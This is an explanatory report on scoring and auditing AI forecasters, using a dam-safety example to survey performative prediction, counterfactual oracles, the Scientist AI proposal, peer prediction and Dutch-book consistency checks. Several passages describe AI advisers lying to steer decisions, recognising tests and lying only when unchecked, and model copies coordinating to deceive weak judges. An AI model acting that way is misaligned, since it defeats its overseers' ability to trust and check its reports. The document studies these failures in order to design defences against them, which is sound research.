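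Scoring the recommendation may be cheaper. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a score equal to the value that the recommended action would have had for the user, given what happened. In the reservoir example, the developer would pay $60,000 whenever the adviser recommends a release, and $100,000 whenever it recommends against one and heavy rain falls. At 55 per cent, a false recommendation costs the developer $5,000 on average, as much as under the $2 million fine, but bad luck can never cost it more than $100,000. The agency can use this score because it sees the rain whether or not it released water. However, the score doesn't reward the adviser for distinguishing a 5 per cent chance from a 50 per cent chance, since the recommendation is the same for both.

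The agency could also cancel the developer's gain. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Boutilier designs payments for an expert with a stake in the decision. In the simplest version here, the agency would charge the developer $5,000 for each release. Even a small proper score would then make honesty optimal. But the agency has to know the gain. If the gain is really $6,000, the agency still needs a fine of $400,000 a point to keep lies within five percentage points of the threshold.

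These payments also have to motivate whatever chooses the reports. A developer cares about money, but an AI system may have acquired other aims in training, and the auditor may not know what those aims are or what payment would outweigh them.

### Forecasts that change the event

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. If the published probability is *p*, the actual probability of a run becomes

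*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Three forecasts come true as stated: 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Mathematicians call these fixed points. An adviser that publishes any of them is honest, although the bank would much prefer the first. The Brier score favours none of them:

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
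| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The adviser gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain. The announcement slightly overstates the probability, but it causes a panic that makes the outcome easier to predict. Under the logarithmic rule, the forecast that scores best is about 97 per cent, which also causes a run.

A misleading forecast can score best even when the adviser's influence is weak and only one forecast would match the real chance once reported. Suppose that forecast is 30 per cent, and raising or lowering it by one percentage point moves the real chance by a fifth of a point in the same direction. An adviser that aims only for the best expected Brier score will report about 23 per cent, which lowers the real chance to about 29 per cent. The forecast is then about five points too low, but the event is slightly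 more predictable, which improves the expected score by more than the error worsens it.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this flaw in some such cases. They also show that if the link between forecast and outcome is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a best-scoring report other than 0 or 100 per cent almost surely differs from the probability it brings about. For the Brier score with two outcomes, they bound the difference by the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 50 per cent. In the last example the bound is 0.2 × 26.7, or 5.3 points, which equals the adviser's error. The bound is largest for forecasts near 0 or 100 per cent, which include most forecasts of disasters.

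With two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as the auditor likes if the auditor knows a limit on the adviser's influence, but the rule's incentives are very uneven. If the real chance can move point for point with the report, keeping the error below one percentage point under this rule means penalizing a small mistake near two thirds about 130,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a simpler class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but only in a particular model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits.

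Oesterheld and colleagues also consider training the adviser to match the outcomes that its last forecast produced, while treating those outcomes as fixed. This removes its incentive to choose a forecast that makes the world more predictable. In the bank example, an adviser that starts at 50 per cent will drift down to 10, but one that starts at 70 will drift up to 90. Both final forecasts are honest, but the starting point determines whether the bank probably survives.

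### Forecasting the effect of each action

Sometimes no single forecast can be accurate. Suppose the agency repairs the dam whenever the reported chance of failure is at least 0.2 per cent, and a repair cuts the chance from 3 to 0.1 per cent. If the adviser reports 3 per cent, the agency repairs the dam and the chance falls to 0.1 per cent. If the adviser reports 0.1 per cent, the agency does nothing and the chance stays at 3 per cent. The agency should ask for two forecasts, one without the repair (3 per cent here) and one with it (0.1 per cent).

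The agency sees only the outcome of the action it takes. Suppose it has two ways to stop a leak. Grouting has a 50 per cent chance of working and a new drain has a 10 per cent chance, and the agency always picks the method with the higher forecast. If the adviser is honest, the agency grouts and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the adviser says that grouting has only a 5 per cent chance, the agency builds the drain and never discovers the lie, and the adviser's honest forecast for the drain earns a better expected score of 0.09.

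In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats the actions alike can reliably reward honesty when the user always takes the action that looks best. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) retells their example. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) finds a similar limit on comparing two decision makers. In one of its settings, no score based only on the outcomes of the actions taken can separate the better-informed one from the other.

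Yiling Chen and colleagues showed that the agency can restore the incentive by sometimes choosing at random. In the model from *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012), the agency fixes a rule before asking for forecasts, and the rule turns them into a probability of taking each action. The incentive is strict only if every action has some chance of being chosen. The agency then divides the adviser's score by the probability the rule gave to the chosen action, as *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) explains.

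Suppose the agency uses the method with the higher forecast nine times in ten and the other method one time in ten. The adviser's expected score is then

0.9 × (grouting score/0.9) + 0.1 × (drain score/0.1) = grouting score + drain score.

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser can't improve its score by steering the agency towards an easier forecast. Honest reports give a score of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. The lie about grouting gives a worse score of 0.4525 + 0.09 = 0.5425.

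The drawback is that the agency builds the wrong drain one time in ten, which cuts its chance of stopping the leak from 50 to 46 per cent. It could build the wrong drain only one time in a hundred, but it would then have to multiply the score for that drain by 100. At $10,000 a point, one unlucky forecast could cost the developer up to $1 million. An agency might be willing to choose at random between two ways of fixing a leak, but it could hardly leave a dangerous dam unrepaired at random. The method also does nothing about outside gains, because the developer's profits still depend on which action the agency takes.

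Competition between advisers may avoid the need for a lottery. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson proposes scoring each adviser by how much it beats its rivals, while the agency judges each action by the most favourable forecast it receives. If one adviser says grouting has a 5 per cent chance of working and another truthfully says 50, the agency grouts and the honest adviser scores higher on average. An adviser gains nothing by steering the agency towards an action whose outcome is easy to predict, because that helps its rivals equally. The argument assumes that at least one rival knows the truth and does not collude.

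### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle", an adviser whose answer cannot influence its own score by changing the outcome. After the adviser answers, a random device occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and the adviser is scored only on those occasions. Its best strategy is therefore to predict what will happen if nobody reads its answer. It can't raise its score by announcing that a bank run is certain and so causing one, because nobody sees the announcement when it is scored.

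A counterfactual oracle is suited to warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that prove false because someone acts on them. The oracle can estimate that the dam has a 3 per cent chance of failing if the oracle gives no warning, and the agency's repair doesn't affect the oracle's score. However, the oracle cannot predict how well the repair will work if the agency would never make it without advice.

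The scheme also makes records grow slowly. In an earlier example, detecting a difference of 0.01 between two advisers' Brier scores took about 1,760 questions. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, the auditor would need about 176,000. The agency must also manage without advice whenever an answer is hidden, even in an emergency. And the adviser must not be able to tell in advance which answers people will see, because it would then have no incentive to make those answers accurate. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* keeps the hidden answers inside the machine's planning model, so the agency always gets advice, but an auditor has to trust that model.

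A counterfactual oracle, which is scored only on answers that nobody reads, is safe only if its only objective is its score. An adviser that also gains from a release of water can still lie to bring one about, because the answers the agency reads are not scored.

### Training an adviser with no stake

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training an adviser that has no preferences about what happens. They call the design the Scientist AI. Most of them work with LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director. He told 80,000 Hours that a predictor rewarded for future accuracy might lie to get more computing power or to make the world easier to predict.

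In the first part of the proposal, a program labels most of the training text as claims that somebody made, with their source and date, and reserves plain factual statements for things such as measurements and proofs. If thousands of websites state that the Earth is flat, the predictor learns that people wrote this. To explain why they wrote it, the predictor must also estimate whether the claim is true. Users can then ask about the dam itself rather than what an engineer would say about it.

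Training then pushes the predictor towards the probabilities that follow from a broad starting set of theories and the fixed data. The training process must be consequence-invariant, meaning it never rewards or selects a predictor because of what its answers cause. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its answers. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) pairs this neutral predictor with a generator that suggests hypotheses and arguments. The generator can be biased, because the predictor evaluates its output.

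In the bank example, the estimator would answer questions like "How likely is a run if the newspaper prints 10 per cent?" A separate program, whose rules people can inspect, would then choose which self-consistent forecast to print. Different rules can select very different forecasts. Bengio and colleagues allow the program to prefer the safest forecast, which is 10 per cent. Fornasiere and colleagues mention choosing the one that commits least about the future, which would be 60 per cent. They also acknowledge that answering such hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem.

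The safety argument starts from the idea that serious, deliberate harm usually requires many coordinated errors. A predictor would have to underestimate danger again and again, in ways that fit together. Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by their training error and argue that dangerous ones are extremely rare in every group when training begins. Because training never rewards harmful consequences, it should not make them much more common. Their theorem is

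chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*,

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group at the start, and *C* limits how many times training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a billion.

The inequality is easy to prove once *C* exists, so the argument depends on how small the two numbers are. For *R*, Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, the system would have to make 10,000 specific errors. If each error had an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance of making them all would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They present this only as an illustration, and it probably overstates the protection, since a single blind spot could cause thousands of related errors.

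The theorem also has little bearing on the dam, where one false number could mislead the agency. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the case does not cover one-off honest mistakes. For those, the agency has to rely on the separate argument that the predictor becomes accurate with enough data and computing power, but that argument doesn't specify how much is needed. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) accepts that such a predictor may withhold knowledge, although he argues that it won't lie.

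Some criticisms of earlier versions of the proposal still partly apply. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that an earlier bound on harm holds only if the system's set of possible theories includes the true one. Checking this would require knowing that the system can model the world well enough, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to establish. The 2026 paper defines danger relative to the predictor's ideal estimates given its data, so its theorem doesn't require the set to include the true theory. But if those estimates are wrong about dams, a predictor that counts as safe under the theorem may still be wrong about them.

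*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting or making causal assumptions, and that its answers might recommend building dangerous agents. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio replies to the first point that the system can learn from records of what people and other machines have done. That seems adequate for common repairs with good records, but weaker for a repair that nobody has tried. A guardrail is supposed to block harmful answers, so the second objection depends on how well the guardrail works.

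### What an outside auditor could check

An auditor with access to the training data could sample it and check whether the labels separate claims from facts. Without that access, the auditor could still ask the adviser the same question in several wordings and compare its estimates for "the dam is sound" and "the engineer says the dam is sound". Bengio and colleagues suggest such tests, but they give only requirements for the labelling process, so there is no finished program to inspect.

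Consequence invariance is harder to check from outside. The auditor could check the training code and logs for any reward based on what happened after people used the predictions. The logs should also show how the developer chose between versions of the model. Keeping the version whose forecasts sold best, or whose deployed forecasts came true most often, would violate consequence invariance. Using the auditor's own scores to choose the next version could also violate it. The formal requirement is stricter, and Bengio and colleagues concede that the predictor's answers alone can hardly establish that it is met.

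The auditor cannot calculate *R* or *C* in practice. Repeated training runs and deliberate searches for dangerous predictors could show that *R* is larger than the developer claims, but finding none would not prove that *R* is small. The auditor also cannot confirm that the starting theories include a correct one. The auditor could at least find out whether the developer trained the predictor from scratch. Bengio says the guarantees no longer hold if the developer adapts an existing language model instead.

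A developer with a stake in the agency's decision could also bias the estimates through its choice of data. If it left out inspection reports from dams that failed, even an honestly trained predictor with no goal of its own would underestimate the danger. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody selects the data to produce a particular effect. To test that assumption, the auditor would need to know which reports were available and which ones the developer used.

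## Questions that resolve too late or never

The agency has to decide about the dam now, but the adviser's estimate won't resolve for twenty years. The agency could score the adviser on hundreds of shorter-range forecasts and trust the long-range one if those scores are good. This assumes that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting, and that the adviser treats both kinds of question alike.

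### From short questions to long ones

An honest adviser may still be bad at long-range forecasts. Suppose it correctly gives a new dam a 0.15 per cent chance of failing this year and assumes that the risk will stay the same. It would then put the chance of failure within twenty years at about 3 per cent. If erosion actually raises the risk by a tenth every year, the chance is about 8 per cent. The auditor could not detect this error by checking the one-year forecast, which is correct in both cases. The auditor would learn more from one-year forecasts for dams of many ages, but only if new dams will age as the old ones did.

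Direct evidence about the accuracy of long-range forecasts is scarce, because testing a ten-year forecast takes ten years. Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, looked for studies that had scored large collections of old long-range forecasts and found only a few, all with serious limitations. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, and others depend on statistics that nobody reliably collects any more.

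In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. One measure was how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, specialists scored 0.97 on the spread of nuclear weapons at 25 years, and generalists scored 0.89. Changes to national borders were harder to predict, with scores of 0.86 at five years. Accuracy fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no advantage at short range.

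These results are encouraging, but the questions concerned things that rarely change, and many may have been easy. The measure also depends only on the order of the forecasts. A forecaster who divided every probability by fifteen, enough to turn 3 per cent into 0.2 per cent for the dam, would get the same score.

The dam estimate is also unusual because failure is so unlikely. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, note that superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions where the likely probabilities were between 10 and 90 per cent. Nobody had tested whether their skill extends to rare catastrophes, and Tetlock and his colleagues expect the usual ways of improving forecasts to help less as events become rarer.

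A good record on questions that resolve soon does not show whether an adviser is strategic, meaning that it lies only when it expects no check. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the adviser is strategic. A strategic adviser would produce the same record on checked questions as an honest one, so after a thousand excellent forecasts the auditor should still put the chance at 10 per cent.

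A forecasting question usually states its own deadline, so an adviser can easily tell that nobody will score a twenty-year forecast soon. Language models can also recognise tests from subtler signs. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on the same scale as the border forecasts, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but the auditor can't assume that it will fail to recognise one.

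### Checking a secret sample

Some questions have answers that the agency could find out now, at a high price. Suppose the adviser estimates the chance of a hidden cavity under each of 1,000 sections of dam, and drilling costs $50,000 a section. Drilling everywhere would cost $50 million. The agency can instead collect all the forecasts, secretly draw a random sample of sections and drill only there. If section *i* has a chance *π*ᵢ of selection and its forecast gets a Brier score of *S*ᵢ, the agency estimates the average score over all *N* sections as

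(1/*N*) × Σ *S*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ,

where the sum covers only the sections it drilled. Each section adds *S*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ with probability *π*ᵢ, so on average it adds *S*ᵢ, just as if the agency had drilled everywhere.

For example, the agency might give 900 ordinary sections a 1 in 100 chance of selection and 100 dangerous ones a 1 in 10 chance. It would drill about 19 holes, for $950,000. Suppose it drills nine ordinary sections, with an average score of 0.05, and ten dangerous ones, with an average of 0.20. The weighted estimate is (9 × 0.05 × 100 + 10 × 0.20 × 10)/1,000 = 0.065. The plain average of the 19 scores would be 0.129, because the sample overrepresents dangerous sections.

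An adviser that tries to maximise its score has as much reason to be honest as if the agency checked everything, provided it can't tell which sections the agency will drill. But the estimated score is noisy, because one unlucky forecast for an ordinary section counts a hundred times. A sample can also miss rare lies. Sixty random checks will include at least one false forecast about 95 per cent of the time if 5 per cent of forecasts are false, but only about 6 per cent of the time if one in 1,000 is. Even when the sample includes a false forecast, a single outcome would rarely prove the probability wrong.

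An auditor can drill to check whether there is a cavity, but no test today, however expensive, can show whether the dam will fail within twenty years or whether it would have failed without a repair. The adviser can tell these questions from the ones about cavities, so random checks on its cavity estimates give it no incentive to be honest about the others.

### When the report changes the chance of a check

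An agency may want to check alarming forecasts more often than reassuring ones. Suppose it checks half of all forecasts of 1 per cent or more and a twentieth of those below, and fines the adviser in proportion to the Brier score. An adviser that believes the probability is 3 per cent has an expected score of 0.0291 if it reports 3 per cent and 0.0295 if it reports 0.9 per cent. Multiplying each score by the chance of a check gives 0.0146 and 0.0015, so lying cuts the expected fine by nine tenths. Dividing each score by the chance of a check removes the incentive to lie but makes some fines very large.

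Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, ask how few checks are enough when penalties are limited and everyone wants a high grade. In their main example, students report their own exam scores and the teacher can retest some of them. If a retest reveals a student's exact score, the best rules use a cutoff. With a cutoff of 50 and a minimum grade of zero, anyone who reports 50 or less gets 50 without a check. A student who reports 80 has a 37.5 per cent chance of a retest and gets zero if the result differs. A liar who reports 80 therefore expects 0.625 × 80 = 50, which was available without lying. In general, for a cutoff *γ*, a report *x* above it and a lowest grade of −*ξ*, the chance of a check is

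(*x* − *γ*)/(*x* + *ξ*).

Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule that keeps students honest and never punishes honest ones can reduce both the number of checks and the inflation of grades. If scores were distributed as they are on the SAT, an American college admissions test, retesting 20 per cent of students would keep average inflation below 5 per cent of the grade.

This rule doesn't work for probabilities, because an outcome of 0 or 1 doesn't reveal the correct forecast. Meir and colleagues therefore also consider retests that are right only on average. They prove that applying a proper score to the students the teacher checks and accepting the other reports as they are can keep students honest only if the teacher checks everyone. A small exaggeration barely lowers a proper score, but it raises the unchecked grade by the full amount. For example, suppose a student's true level is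 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the chance of a retest equals the report *x*. A student with a retest result of *s* gets 2*sx* − *x*², and an unchecked student gets *x*. The expected grade is then *x* − *x*³, which is 0.375 for an honest report but 0.385 for a report of 0.58.

They solve the problem by making the student's expected grade a proper score over the whole lottery, including the chance of no check. The chance of a retest still equals the report, but an unchecked student gets *x* + 1/4 and a checked one gets 2*s* − 3/4. A student whose true level is *t* then expects

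2*tx* − *x*² + 1/4,

which is highest when *x* equals *t*. At a true level of 0.5, an honest report earns 0.5 on average and a report of 0.6 earns 0.49. The drawback is that some students get up to 0.25 more than they deserve, and the teacher has to retest half the class if ability is evenly spread.

The same rule could apply to forecasts, since an outcome is also a noisy measure of its probability. But it would save little when dangers are rare. An adviser that wants the agency to think a section is sound, and reports a 97 per cent chance that it is, would face a check 97 per cent of the time.

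### Predicting another group's forecast

When no check is possible, the auditor can score advisers against each other. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters into two separate teams. Each forecaster's prize shrinks with the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to research the question well and report honestly, each forecaster's best guess at that median is their own best estimate of the truth.

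Other equilibria remain, as an example from the paper shows. Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Agreeing on any of these answers is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and expect that their own modelling would give the same answer, 500 million is the only equilibrium left.

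Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from using information that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, which are less likely to miss information. If each of 50 members has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5 per cent chance that they all miss it. Larger teams would not help if the adviser had private sensors inside the dam. It would have to ignore its readings to match a team without them, and the agency would lose the knowledge that made the adviser useful.

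Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, less than a month ahead. One group competed for prizes based on real outcomes, the reciprocal scoring group competed for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a third group had no incentive to be accurate. Their median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, on a scale where lower is better. The first two groups did not differ significantly, although the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse on a second measure that used the full range of each forecast.

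The experiment shows that people will work to predict the forecasts of a panel they trust. It doesn't show what happens when nobody is scored against real outcomes, because the superforecasters in the study were. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose using the method for long-range scenarios, where there would be no outcomes to score the panel against.

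### Markets that resolve themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, let advisers see and revise each other's forecasts. The advisers report one at a time, and after each report the market closes with a fixed small probability. The last report then takes the place of the outcome. If an adviser moved the forecast from *p* to *q* and the final report is *r*, it receives

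*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The last few advisers receive a flat fee instead. An adviser that raises the dam forecast from 0.2 to 3 per cent earns 0.054 if the final report also gives 3 per cent, and loses 0.023 if the final report gives 0.2 per cent.

The flat fee is necessary because an adviser might otherwise mislead the adviser whose forecast determines its pay. Suppose the first adviser's evidence could only have led it to 49 or 99 per cent, and it believes 49. The second adviser knows almost nothing and will roughly copy what it hears. Leaving out the part of the payment that depends on the previous forecast, the first adviser receives about −0.693 if it reports honestly. If it says 99 per cent instead, the second adviser follows and the payment rises to about −0.055.

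This trick stops working when enough advisers with independent evidence report in between, because their evidence outweighs the lie. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then each adviser's best strategy if the others are honest. They assume that the advisers are rational and share the same prior beliefs, that each has at least a minimum amount of evidence, and that their evidence is independent given the outcome.

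In another equilibrium, every adviser repeats the same figure regardless of what they know. Only the first adviser could then earn anything, so this is less attractive than honesty. The advisers could also all swap the meanings of yes and no.

The design has little experimental support so far. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses an ordinary prediction market on whether scientific studies would replicate. The replications took too long, so the organisers resolved the market at its final prices. The market had predicted 75 per cent of the replications correctly, but its traders had expected to be paid according to real outcomes. The review argues that a market is a bubble with no underlying value if its traders know it will resolve at its own price. Srinivasan and colleagues' payments and random closing address part of this objection, but only if the later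 advisers are independent and honest.

### Peer prediction with a weaker judge

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply a related method, peer prediction, to language models. A small model acts as judge. It estimates how likely model B's answer is, first without seeing model A's answer and then after seeing it. Model A's score is

ln(probability of B's answer, given A's answer) − ln(probability of B's answer).

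If A's answer raises the judge's estimate from 10 to 40 per cent, A scores ln 4, or 1.39. If it lowers the estimate to 5 per cent, A scores −0.69. The judge doesn't need to know which answer is correct.

When the models and the judge have the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues show that this still holds approximately when prior beliefs differ, if there are enough models and judges from the same varied population. But other equilibria may give equal rewards. If every model swapped yes and no and the judge learned to expect it, the answers would predict each other as well as honest answers do.

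In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers. They then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using a judge about sixty times smaller. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than having a judge with 7 billion parameters grade the answers directly. In other tests, direct grading did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked at more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak judge relies more on the model's answer because it can't work out the answer alone, so a misleading answer does more damage to its prediction.

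The results varied widely. In one pairing, a 3-billion-parameter judge gave the honest version of a 7-billion-parameter model the higher score only 44 per cent of the time, worse than chance. The correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The questions had known answers, and the models replied with several hundred words of reasoning. No one has tested whether a small judge could use such replies to tell a 3 per cent chance of dam failure from a 0.2 per cent chance.

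### Statements that no observation can settle

Some statements have no resolution date. If the dam fails, that confirms "the dam will fail one day" and refutes "the dam will never fail", but no observation can refute the first statement or confirm the second. No observation can either confirm or refute "there is a date after which the reservoir never again falls below this mark". If the level falls below the mark, the date may still lie ahead, and if it hasn't fallen yet, it may do so later.

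*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) turns such statements into a game between two players. In the simplest version, the player defending the reservoir statement names a date, such as 1 January 2030. The opponent then names a later date, such as 1 July 2041. If the reservoir is below the mark on that later date, the opponent wins a dollar. Otherwise, the defender wins it. Traders bid for the right to play the defender, and the price takes the place of a probability.

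An honest trader bids what the game is worth to them, which may differ from their probability that the statement is true. A trader who is sure that the date exists but can't name it would bid very little. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that some such gap is unavoidable, because for sufficiently complex statements no computable payment or scoring rule can converge to the right value in every case. The price can also mislead if the opponent is weak or deliberately loses. And the game can't settle what would have happened to the dam without a repair, because it ends with an observation that somebody must be able to make.

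### When the advisers are copies

All these methods rely on advisers that are at least partly independent. Copies of one model share the same training and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement adds little evidence even if they are honest. Dishonest copies may be able to coordinate without communicating, since each can predict the others' answers.

Under reciprocal scoring, two teams of copies can win the full prize by agreeing on any figure. In a self-resolving market, copies can do better by lying than by telling the truth. Suppose the market opens at 50 per cent and every copy believes that the dam has a 3 per cent chance of failing. If the first copy says 3 per cent and the others repeat it, the group earns 0.56 plus the flat fees. If they all say 0.2 per cent, it earns 0.68 plus the same fees. The group earns more because it has moved the forecast further from its starting point,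 and only an independent adviser at the end could contradict the false figure.

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on four copies of one model, some of them instructed to deceive. With a judge of similar size, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, the deceptive copies scored better. With a much smaller judge, the honest copies still scored better when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. The copies were not trying to coordinate their answers, so the experiment probably understates the danger.

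The auditor can hire advisers from different developers and keep their identities secret. This makes coordination harder, though models trained on much of the same text may still share errors. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest putting trusted advisers last in the market. Those advisers would need enough independent knowledge of the dam to correct a false figure, and an agency that had such advisers could ask them directly.

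## Checking estimates against each other

An auditor with only one adviser and no outcomes to score can still compare the adviser's estimates with each other. If two estimates cannot both be right, the auditor has found an error without knowing the correct probabilities. This works as well for a twenty-year forecast as for tomorrow's weather.

### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a set of stated probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it, meaning a combination of bets that makes a profit in every possible outcome. If some probability distribution fits all the stated probabilities, every bet at the odds they imply has an average profit of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of those bets. A combination that averages zero cannot make a profit in every outcome. De Finetti also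 proved that if no distribution fits, some combination of bets at those odds does make a profit in every outcome.

A computer can look for that combination. The auditor first lists the events that the adviser has judged and the probability *p*ᵢ it gave to each. Next come the possible worlds, meaning every combination of those events that could logically occur. The computer then chooses a stake *b*ᵢ for each event, positive to bet on it and negative to bet against it. In any one world the profit is

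Σ *b*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ),

where *w*ᵢ is 1 if event *i* happens in that world and 0 if it doesn't. The computer makes the profit in the worst world as large as possible, while keeping the total size of the stakes to one unit. This is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly unless the list of worlds is enormous. If the best guaranteed profit is zero, the figures are coherent.

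*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model forecast a share's next-day return, measured in units of the share's recent volatility. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a fall of up to one unit, 0.3833 to a rise of less than one unit (or no change), and 0.8167 to either of these. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. At these odds, a bettor can buy a bet paying a third on each part for 0.2611 in total and sell a bet paying a third on the whole range for 0.2722. The bettor keeps the difference of 0.0111 whatever happens, because the payouts cancel if the return lands in the range and no bet pays out if it lands outside.

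The guaranteed profit also measures how far the figures are from being coherent. The smallest adjustment that makes them add up is to raise both parts by 0.0111 and lower the whole by 0.0111. A profit of 0.2 would mean that at least one figure had to move by 20 percentage points.

### Chess positions and ten rules

Fluri and colleagues applied the idea to chess, testing Leela Chess Zero on up to 400,000 positions for each of several rules. For example, a position's value should not change when a player makes the only legal move, or when the auditor rotates a board that has no pawns. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting the board changed its rating by more than 0.5 in about one position in 1,100. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced such failures by a factor of only three to seven.

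Random checks seldom find rare errors. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and combines the positions that produced the largest contradictions. This raised the share of failures above 0.5 from 0.05 per cent to between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent. An auditor should therefore concentrate on areas where an adviser's estimates have already contradicted each other.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten rules to forecasts of real events. They tested models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini on questions from forecasting websites and on others that they generated from news articles. All the questions had resolved, so they could compare each model's violations with its Brier score. A positive correlation in this table means that the less consistent models were also less accurate:

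| Check | What must hold | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same event in other words has the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
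| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
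| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two rules that multiply conditional probabilities predicted accuracy best. Part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy arises because better models tend to do better on both. A model's error rate on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had a correlation of 0.55 with its Brier score on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions, not far below the correlations for the combined checks.

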